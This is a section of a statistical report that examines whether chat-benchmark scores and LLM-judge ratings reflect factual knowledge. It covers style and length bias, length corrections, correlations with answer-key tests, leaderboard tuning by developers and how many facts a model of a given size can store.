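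The same judge gave the style rating and the verdict in the same reply, so the correlation of 0.999 between them doesn't prove that style decides the verdict. The judge may have formed one general impression and expressed it twice, which psychologists call a halo effect. The tested models also ranged from a very weak one with 125 million parameters to versions of GPT-4. Over such a range, the better models are better at almost everything, and the correlation for correctness was also high, at 0.881.

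A factor analysis in the paper's appendix supports the halo explanation. This method looks for a few hidden quantities behind many ratings, and here it was applied to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. One general factor accounted for 41 percent of the variation, and correctness, completeness and style contributed to it almost equally. A second factor, in which correctness had the largest weight, accounted for 12 percent. The published weights imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the correctness and style ratings of the same answer. The ratings therefore separate correctness from style only partly, and the altered answers are better evidence of what the judge rewards.

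People have the same problem. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, showed crowd workers some answers next to the wrong prompt. The workers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, though they had been told to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares the halo effect in 12 language models and in human raters marking two sets of essays. On each set, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

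### Human raters and confident errors

An earlier study, *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), is the most direct human counterpart to the altered-answer experiment. Wu and Aji took 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer with specified flaws. They then checked and corrected the versions by hand. Minor errors were mostly invented names or wrong numbers. Major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 compared all the versions in pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country compared a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji turned the comparisons into ratings on the chess scale, as Chatbot Arena does.

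| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
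| No factual errors, bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Among the crowd workers, three major errors lowered an answer's rating by 66 points, and halving its length lowered it by 121. The crowd workers would prefer the correct long answer to the one with three major errors only about 59 percent of the time, counting a tie as half a win. For the experts, the figure is about 83 percent. The experts' ratings are rough because they come from few comparisons, but the difference is large.

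GPT-4 penalized errors much more heavily than the crowd did. With GPT-4 as the judge, one minor error lowered an answer's score by 67 points, three minor errors by 276, and three major errors by 621. The penalty depends on the number and seriousness of the errors, so the 13 percent penalty that Feuer and colleagues measured doesn't apply to every wrong answer. These answers were also only about 100 words long, which makes three errors hard to miss. Even so, GPT-4 rated the badly wrong answers above factually correct ones with bad grammar.

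Wu and Aji then asked for separate ratings of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved GPT-4's judgments, especially of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to those of the crowd workers, who hadn't checked the facts.

Crowd workers are even less likely to notice an error when the answer sounds confident. Hosking and colleagues tested this with five models, which wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers added a hidden instruction to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers, paid 60 pence per pair of answers, marked factual errors and were instructed to check on Google or Wikipedia. The three researchers also checked a sample themselves. The table excludes refusals.

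| Tone of the answer | Answers with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowd workers found the fewest. The crowd reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but less than a tenth as many in the assertive ones. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each tone, so the increase they found, from 20 to 25 percent, could be chance, but the gap between them and the crowd is too large to be explained by chance.

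A different group of workers rated the overall quality of the answers, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. The cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings. They also contained the fewest errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. When a model lacks the answer to a question, a confident guess will therefore be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. This may also help explain why crowd workers were so impressed by Gudibande and colleagues' imitations of ChatGPT, which had learned its authoritative tone but not its accuracy.

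### Correcting for length and formatting

One remedy is to estimate the effect of style statistically and subtract it. For AlpacaEval, Dubois and colleagues model the probability that the judge prefers the answer $z_m$ of model $m$ to the baseline's answer $z_b$ on instruction $x$ as

$$\sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

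As in the formula for preference optimisation, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The first term, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in general strength between the models. The second term is the effect of length. It divides the difference in length by its standard deviation and applies $\tanh$, so that the judge's response to extra text levels off once an answer is already much longer. $\phi_{m,b}$ is the strength of this effect for the two models. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi_m$ and $\psi_b$ let it affect the two models differently.

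The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero. To test the correction, the team told models to be as detailed or as concise as possible. The uncorrected win rate of one GPT-4 version rose from 22.9 percent when concise to 64.3 percent when detailed, even though the model had the same knowledge both times. Its corrected win rate rose only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

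The correction also erased a small model's lead over a large one. Before it, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B from Snorkel AI, entered with the best of 16 attempts at each answer, beat the baseline 34.9 percent of the time, compared with 15.8 percent for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The small model's answers were more than twice as long as GPT-4's. After the correction, the two were nearly tied, at 30.0 and 30.2 percent.

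Scores corrected for length can also be manipulated. Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the failures of the cut answers to their length, which raised the win rate from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Adding a penalty on large length effects reduced it to 12.2 percent.

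LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar correction for votes on Chatbot Arena. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{s=1}^{4}\gamma_s z_s\right), \qquad z_s = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_s^A - f_s^B}{f_s^A + f_s^B}\right)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths. The four features $f_s$ are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. Dividing by the sum measures the difference relative to the total, so the difference between 40 and 20 tokens counts for much more than the difference between 520 and 500. When LMSYS fitted all the terms together, length had a coefficient of 0.249 and the three formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. If normalising means scaling to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer that is longer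 by one standard deviation wins about 56 percent of the time against an otherwise equal one.

The effect was modest, but it reordered models with similar ratings. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, from 6th to 18th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Some of the small models' success had evidently come from presentation. But GPT-4o-mini still shared 11th place with one version of GPT-4 Turbo and ranked ahead of another.

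Style includes more than these four features. Arena's *Sentiment Control* also corrects for the number of emojis and the tone of the answer, which a language model sorts into five categories from very negative to very positive. After this correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. Human voters therefore don't always object to sarcasm the way GPT-4o-mini did.

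All these corrections rely on observed differences between answers, and LMSYS acknowledges that length may go together with real quality. A model that knows more about a subject may write a longer answer because it includes more facts. The regression can then attribute the benefit of those facts to length and underrate the model. Attempts to remove a bias can also create the opposite one. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined RewardBench, a test for models that score answers. Its designers had ensured that the better answer in a pair was no longer than the worse one. As a result, always choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7 percent of pairs.

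### Giving the judge an answer key

A judge that is given the correct answer can check a fact without relying on its own knowledge. In the procedure described in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), the judge receives the question, the model's answer and a reference answer, and gives 4 points if the two answers match, 2 if they match partly and 0 if they don't. A second prompt presents the same texts in a different order, in case the order influences the judge. The final score is the average of the two ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

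This works much better than judging by general impression. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), such a judge agreed with people on 88.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. It accepted only about 3 percent of the answers that people considered wrong, but it rejected 15 percent of those they considered right, for example because an answer was accurate but not specific enough. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025), a model that checked 500 individual facts correctly judged 92 percent of those in short answers and 94 percent of those in long ones.

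*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges reference answers that were deliberately swapped to contradict what the judges had learned in training. The judges often graded by what they had learned, even though they were instructed to follow the reference. This may do little harm with well-known facts, since what the judge learned is usually right. The judge is more likely to be wrong about obscure facts, which are also the facts on which a small and a large model are most likely to differ.

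Weaker judges also have trouble counting errors. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), researchers put more and more factual errors into answers and checked whether the scores fell accordingly. Six open-weight models that judged with a reference generally did worse than other automatic methods. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, the reported correlations between errors and score are −0.63 and −0.79, where −1 would be perfect.

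Ratings of single answers are unreliable without a reference. According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), when a judge rated the same answer ten times, at least a fifth of the ratings differed from the most common one. The ratings were also too generous, because most answers look good when there is nothing to compare them with. To make up for the missing reference, Arena-Hard has the judge write its own solution first, but the judge can't include facts it doesn't know. When Feuer and colleagues removed that step, the judgments hardly changed.

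Expert raters are an expensive alternative, and Wu and Aji could afford them for only 200 of 5,280 comparisons. They may be hard to replace in specialised fields. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on a Polish legal exam and found that automatic grades differed substantially from those of human examiners.

### How well judges of 2025 and 2026 catch errors

The judges in most of these experiments are old models, and newer ones are better at marking answers. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares several newer judges with legal experts at deciding whether answers met the items on a checklist. Agreement with the experts was 0.726 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.715 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 passed 66.3 percent of the items, and a majority of the experts passed 67.7 percent. The judges showed no sign of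 favouring models from their own company, and they agreed with the experts least on those models' answers.

Even so, the best judges miss errors, and they differ a great deal. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports how well models find faulty steps in chains of reasoning. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 on a measure that combines finding real errors with avoiding false alarms, ten points ahead of the next model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus was usually right when it reported an error, but it found only 62.5 percent of the errors. Because these were errors of reasoning, the results are only indirect evidence of how well judges catch factual errors.

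Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten reasoning models judge whether the answers in 600 question-answer pairs were accurate. Design choices rarely changed how often a judge was right, but they strongly affected how lenient it was. Detailed instructions lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

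A lenient judge can make a small model look closer to a large one even if the judge treats both models alike. Suppose a large model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and a small one 40 percent, and the judge accepts every right answer and 30 percent of the wrong ones. The large model then scores 72 percent and the small one 58. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14 because the small model has more wrong answers for the judge to accept.

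The worst result for recent judges comes from Chen and colleagues, whose experiment resembled that of Feuer and colleagues but used more careful edits. They showed seven judges scientific claims with their evidence and asked whether the claims overstated the evidence. Some edits changed only the wording, while others changed the meaning enough to change the correct verdict, as human annotators confirmed. The researchers set the judges' thresholds so that all seven were about equally likely to keep their verdict when only the wording changed. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5 percent of the wording-only edits but changed it after only 31.9 percent of the edits that called for a change.

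All seven judges were better at noticing that a claim now covered more cases than that it had become more certain, for instance when a "may" was removed. The crowd workers who overlooked errors in assertive answers had a similar weakness, but the judges had to assess whether evidence supports a claim, which is harder than checking a date or a name.

A judge's agreement with human voters, which developers usually cite in its defense, is weak evidence that it judges well. Chen and colleagues reproduced 67.4 percent of MT-Bench's human votes with a program that used only the surface form of the two answers. A judge that had learned only which surface features people prefer would therefore agree with them fairly often.

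### What the corrections can't add

If all the remedies worked perfectly, style would have no effect and the judge would catch every error. The score would then measure how well a model handles the benchmark's prompts, but it would still give little evidence of whether the model knows facts that the prompts don't ask for.

Suppose, for example, that 40 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions depend on an obscure fact, and that a small model wins only 20 percent of those against a large one. If the two models are equally good on the other 765, the small model wins half of them, and its overall win rate is (8 + 382.5) / 805, or 48.5 percent. The standard error is about 1.8 points if every comparison is a win or a loss, so the result looks like a tie. With enough votes, the difference would be measurable on Arena, but it would be only about ten rating points, and a slight difference in coding ability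 could produce the same gap.

Choosing more factual prompts is an obvious way to make a chat benchmark a better test of knowledge. Feuer and colleagues tried something similar by replacing Arena-Hard's prompts with questions from Reddit forums such as AskHistorians, and the ranking of the models barely changed. They concluded that the judge's scores depend little on the subject. However, most models in their study were versions of Llama-3-8B and had been pretrained on the same text about history, so there may have been little difference in knowledge for the new questions to reveal.

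## Correlations across many models: when chat rankings track knowledge and when they do not

Another way to find out whether chat scores measure knowledge is to compare many existing models' scores on chat benchmarks with their scores on tests that have an answer key. If chat scores depend on knowledge, models that do well on one should also do well on the other. The usual measure is the correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. A rank correlation compares only the order of the models on each test and ignores how far apart their scores are.

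These correlations are the best evidence in favour of parity claims, because they are often high across models of very different strength.

### Where the rankings agree

Some of the highest correlations come from *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024), a test designed to rank models the way Chatbot Arena does, but using an answer key. The researchers collected about 2 million questions that people had written on the web and matched a sample of them to the most similar questions in existing tests. Of the resulting 4,000 questions, about 31 percent come from TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions, and 21 percent from MMLU. GPT-3.5 Turbo checks short answers against the key and identifies which option a model chose, but it doesn't rate style. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.93, and 0.96 for a harder selection of 1,000 questions.

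A test of mostly factual questions therefore put the models in almost the same order as the voters did. Other comparisons also found close agreement. *Project MPG* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.77 between Arena scores and MMLU, and a rank correlation of 0.85, across about a dozen models, judging by the p-values. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) reports strong positive correlations between the Arena ratings of 17 models and their accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, in every language tested. Chiang and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert raters' judgments.

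Ni and colleagues also tested the base versions of several chat models. The base and chat versions' scores correlated at 0.95, which suggested to them that voters care more about what a model acquires in pretraining than about what post-training adds. However, they noticed that post-training made more difference to some of the smaller models, and it is small models that are claimed to match large ones.

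The agreement also depends heavily on the test. Ni and colleagues report a rank correlation with Arena of 0.78 for GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but only 0.37 for BoolQ, which contains yes-or-no questions that people had typed into Google. The BoolQ questions are closer in topic to what people ask chatbots, so a similar topic is evidently not enough to produce a high correlation. *Auto-Arena* (2024) compares nine models and reports rank correlations with Arena of 0.56 for MMLU and 0.37 for GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. The correlations there for MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and the length-corrected AlpacaEval were between 0.82 and 0.86.

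*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives an even higher figure for Arena-Hard, 98.6 percent. But these last comparisons are between benchmarks that have no answer key, so they aren't evidence about knowledge.

*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) compares human ratings of chat models in many areas with the models' results on 160 tests with answer keys. Ratings in most areas correlated highly with the tests, but ratings for open question answering, the area closest to plain factual recall, did not. This suggests that the link between chat ratings and test results may be weakest for factual knowledge, the subject of this report. However, the study covered only four models, and with so few, a correlation can easily be high or low by accident.

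Still, if one model's Arena rating is 200 points higher than another's, then with no other information, the higher-rated model probably also knows more.

### Eight top models

Feuer and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion from eight top-performing models. They compared two chat benchmarks, Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena, with two collections of tests with answer keys, LiveBench and Stanford University's HELM. The intervals in the table are this report's own, calculated from their correlations and the number of models.

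| Pair | Correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench | 0.94 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 | −0.05 to 0.94 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 | −0.10 to 0.93 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 | −0.30 to 0.89 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 | −0.42 to 0.86 |

Tests of the same kind agree closely, and tests of different kinds agree less. Feuer and colleagues describe the correlation between chat benchmarks and answer-key tests as weak. But eight models are very few, as a standard calculation called the Fisher transformation shows. It converts a correlation $r$ into a quantity whose random error is roughly normal and depends only on the number of models $n$:

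$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For HELM and Chatbot Arena, the Fisher transformation converts $r = 0.68$ to $z = 0.83$. With eight models, the standard error is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, so the 95 percent interval for $z$ runs from −0.05 to 1.71. Converted back to correlations, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.94. The data are therefore compatible with no relation and with one as close as that between HELM and LiveBench. These intervals are only rough because the formula assumes a random sample, and these eight top models were hand-picked.

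The table is better evidence that some correlations are weaker than others, because every row uses the same eight models. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between 0.94 (HELM with LiveBench) and 0.40 (HELM with Arena-Hard). HELM therefore probably agrees less with Arena-Hard than with LiveBench. For the difference between 0.94 and 0.68 (HELM with Chatbot Arena), the p-value is about 0.11, so that difference could well be chance. The table can't establish that the correlation between chat rankings and answer-key tests is weak.

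Feuer and colleagues also cite BenchBench, a tool by Perlitz and colleagues (2024) that scores how well a benchmark agrees with a chosen group of others. Against four collections of tests with answer keys, the highest score was 2.2, and the best chat benchmark scored 0.69. Against four chat benchmarks, the highest score was 1.8, and the best answer-key benchmark scored 1.4. These results are consistent with the table, though the second gap is fairly small. *LiveBench* (2024) also reports generally similar trends on LiveBench, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard, but some models were noticeably stronger on one than on another.

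A more recent comparison also found little agreement between rankings of strong models. In *LivingArena* (2026), models compete by probing each other's knowledge. The tournament's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.41 with Chatbot Arena for ten models and 0.31 with MMLU-Pro for six. GPT-5.5 won the tournament and had the highest MMLU-Pro score of the six, but was fifth of the ten on Arena. Claude Opus 4.6 was first on Arena and sixth in the tournament. These samples are as small as Feuer and colleagues', so the same caution applies.

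The order of the top models is also partly noise. In the June 2026 snapshot that *LivingArena* uses, 24 points separate the first and fifth models on Arena, so the first would beat the fifth only about 53 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003 percent of the votes can change which model comes first.

### How size can make the two scores agree

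The high correlations and the low ones can both be right, because they come from different ranges of models. Shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among schoolchildren of all ages, because both increase with age, but hardly at all among children in the same class. Similarly, chat rankings and knowledge could both increase with model size, and so correlate strongly across models of many sizes but much less among models of similar size.

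The following example is invented, but it shows how large the effect can be. Let $s$ be the base-10 logarithm of a model's size, so that a model with ten times as many parameters has an $s$ that is higher by 1. Let its knowledge score $K$ and its chat score $C$ be

$$K = 16s, \qquad C = 10s + t$$

where $t$ is the developer's skill at tuning the model for chat. It is independent of size and has a standard deviation of 10 points. Tuning has no effect on knowledge, so size is the only thing that the two scores have in common. If $s$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ among the models in a sample, the correlation between the scores is

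$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

The correlation is 0.71 in a sample with $\sigma = 1$, where sizes typically differ by a factor of ten or more, and 0.10 in a sample with $\sigma = 0.1$, where all the models are about the same size. The two tests work the same way in both samples, and only the choice of models differs.

Ni and colleagues' results can be used to look for this pattern in real models. Their table gives Arena ratings, ranging from 927 to 1287, for 34 of the models they tested, along with each model's accuracy on the TriviaQA and MMLU questions in MixEval. The correlations between rating and accuracy calculated from these figures are much lower among the 15 models rated between 1100 and 1199 than across all 34.

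| Correlation of Arena rating with accuracy on | All 34 models | 15 models rated 1100 to 1199 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA questions | 0.84 | 0.16 |

With only 15 models, both correlations are imprecise, with an interval of −0.39 to 0.62 for TriviaQA and 0.13 to 0.85 for MMLU. But models with similar ratings can clearly differ a lot in how much they recall. Llama-3-8B and Mistral Large are three rating points apart, yet they answered 71.7 and 88.3 percent of the trivia questions correctly. MMLU may have correlated more strongly with the ratings because it also tests reasoning, which helps with many Arena prompts too.

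### What a tie between unequal models means

A parity claim concerns two models that differ greatly in size but have the same chat score. If one model in the invented example is ten times the size of another, its knowledge score is 16 points higher, and its size alone also puts it 10 points ahead in chat. For the two to have the same chat score, the smaller one's tuning must have added 10 more points than the larger one's. Its knowledge score is still 16 points lower, as their sizes alone would predict. The correlation of 0.71 across all models doesn't help here, because models of such different sizes tie in chat only when tuning has made up for the difference.

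The example is exaggerated because it makes knowledge depend on size alone. Real models of the same size differ in how much they know, for instance because they were trained on different text. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 8 points, and each point of knowledge adds 0.625 points to the chat score, the rate at which the two scores rise together with size. The small model may now have tied because it is better tuned, because it knows unusually much for its size, or both. If all these differences follow normal distributions, the average knowledge gap in such a tie is 12.8 points instead of 16, so the tie is only weak evidence for the parity claim.

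The result depends on how much tuning varies. If its standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, the average gap in a tie would be only 8 points. But two of Feuer and colleagues' versions of Llama-3-8B differed threefold on Arena-Hard, which suggests that tuning still varied a great deal in 2024.

The pairs of models in parity claims also aren't a random sample. Developers have reason to announce that a small model has tied with a large one, but not that it has lost. So the small models the public hears about are likely to be those with unusually good tuning or luck with the votes.

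### Private testing and tuning for the leaderboard

Developers can also select for a high score before publishing. Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that some companies tested several versions of a model there under anonymous names, then published only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside more than 400 public ones.

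The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Even if all the variants were equally good, some would score higher by chance, and the developer would pick one of those. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect, but their paper reports its size inconsistently, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation between models. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

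A rough calculation supports Arena on this point. The margin of error of about ±20 points after 1,000 votes corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, which falls to about 6 after 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so luck alone would add about 13 points. A 13-point lead means winning about 52 percent of the time.

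The variants may differ in quality, however. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of their model Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests, and they scored 1097 and 1059. Given the published margins of error, the difference is probably more than chance. (Two identical copies of a smaller model scored 1069 and 1052, a difference well within the noise, as Arena pointed out.) When variants do differ in quality, new votes won't remove the advantage of picking the best one. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, though "best" here means most popular with voters. The variants probably share a base model and differ only in post-training. If so, they have roughly the same factual knowledge, and picking the best one mostly selects for tuning.

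Developers can also train on what Arena users ask. A company with a model on the site sees the prompts users send to that model, and users often ask the same things. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To measure how much training on Arena data helps, they fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere base model, keeping the total amount of training the same but varying the share of Arena data. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers to Arena-Hard's prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B.

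| Share of Arena data in fine-tuning | Arena-Hard win rate against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 percent | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 percent | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The copy trained on the most Arena data tied with Llama, and the copy trained on none won less than a quarter of the time, but their MMLU scores were almost the same. Arena replied that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, so the experiment can't measure how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard. That objection to the claim about Arena is fair, but the result is still evidence about chat benchmarks, and it fits the earlier training experiments, in which chat scores also rose a great deal without any increase in knowledge scores.

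The best-known case of tuning for the leaderboard is Llama 4. In April 2025, Arena's operators said that Meta's entry, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. They promised to add the version Meta had released and to update their rules (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Arena has since changed its rules. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it planned to mark a score as provisional if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the label it introduced on September 18, 2025, applies more broadly. Any model tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until enough new votes come in. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires a developer that wants an early listing to confirm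 in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Developers may still test several variants and get the results privately.

These rules deal with lucky scores and the substitution of one model for another. They don't prevent a developer from choosing the variant that voters like best, and probably no leaderboard could, since a developer can always run similar tests with its own users.

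### Does knowledge separate from other abilities?

If models had a level of knowledge separate from their skill at reasoning or writing, their scores on knowledge tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on other tests. Factor analysis, which Feuer and colleagues applied to a single judge's ratings, can test for such groups among benchmarks.

Early studies of benchmark results didn't find a separate knowledge factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reviews two of them. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed the HELM results of 29 language models and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The tests of factual knowledge fell under comprehension, along with summarisation and some logic tasks. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to fit separate factors for knowledge,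 reasoning and other human-like abilities to the results of 591 language models, but failed. The statistical model that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for 65.6 percent of the variation, and a second factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

Later studies found a general factor that explained even more of the variation among models. It accounted for 75 percent across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90 percent across 19 models and five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). A second factor in that study explained another 7 percent. It separated school mathematics and coding from harder mathematics and science questions, and MMLU aligned with neither group.

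Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 chat models on 56 benchmarks. For pairs of benchmarks, they predicted which questions each model would get right, using either a single ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored each prediction by the probability that it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one. Using separate abilities raised this probability by only 0.011 for pairs of one knowledge test and one reasoning test, and by 0.016 for pairs of two reasoning tests. A knowledge test was therefore no easier to distinguish from a reasoning test than two reasoning tests were from each other.

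This may be only weak evidence for parity claims, which infer that a model equals a larger one in knowledge because it equals it in some other abilities. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and almost every ability rises with size over such a range. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability before comparing the tests. Quite different abilities may therefore look like one ability in this sample, just as shoe size and vocabulary rise together across a whole school.

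Kearns argues that this has largely happened, and that the general factor mostly stands in for size. In Burnell and colleagues' data, for example, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, and applied it to a large sample of results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, the public collection of test scores that Ilić and Gignac had also used. The statistical model fitted these results better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared.

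Parameter count can't be the whole explanation, though, because it accounted for only 25 percent of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. The amount and quality of the training text probably account for some of the rest.

Other analyses do find differences between knowledge and other abilities. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. The total score followed accuracy in subjects outside science and mathematics more closely than accuracy within them. The top 50 models by total score left out about 22 percent of the 50 best models for science and mathematics. Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mainly measures how well models retrieve facts, and that a model can be better at retrieving facts than at reasoning, or the reverse. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports one exception to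 its general factor, a correlation of 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and the coding test HumanEval.

General factors are also less useful for predicting results on new tests. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) estimated two general factors from each system's other results. These factors explained between 22 and 39 percent of the differences between systems on new benchmarks, which leaves most of the differences unexplained.

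How closely two benchmarks agree can depend more on how they are scored than on what they measure. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks scored by a judge model mostly formed a group of their own. Whether two benchmarks both used a judge helped predict how closely they would agree (a coefficient of 0.53), but whether both measured the same ability did not (−0.06). This analysis covered tests of reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, but no knowledge tests, so it is only indirect evidence about chat benchmarks and knowledge.

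## How many facts a model of a given size can hold

Existing models differ in too many ways for their test scores to isolate the effect of size on knowledge. To isolate it, researchers invent facts that no model has seen, train models of different sizes on them and measure how many bits each one stores. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one university out of 300 equally likely ones, for example, takes $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2 bits.

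### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major subject and employer, plus the city where the employer has its headquarters. It then wrote a short biography in English, choosing among 50 sentence templates for each item. The researchers knew how many options there were, so they could calculate exactly how much information one biography contains:

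$$\log_2(2 \times 67{,}200 \times 200 \times 300 \times 100 \times 263) \approx 47.6 \text{ bits}$$

The factors are the numbers of possible pronouns, birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. The employer's city adds no information because it follows from the employer. The name adds a little more, about 7 bits per person if there are a million people and 160 million possible names.

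The team trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on these biographies, with 1 million to 500 million parameters and 10,000 to 10 million people. A model can be fairly sure of a fact without being certain, so they calculated the stored bits from the probabilities it gave to the right answers. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P}$$

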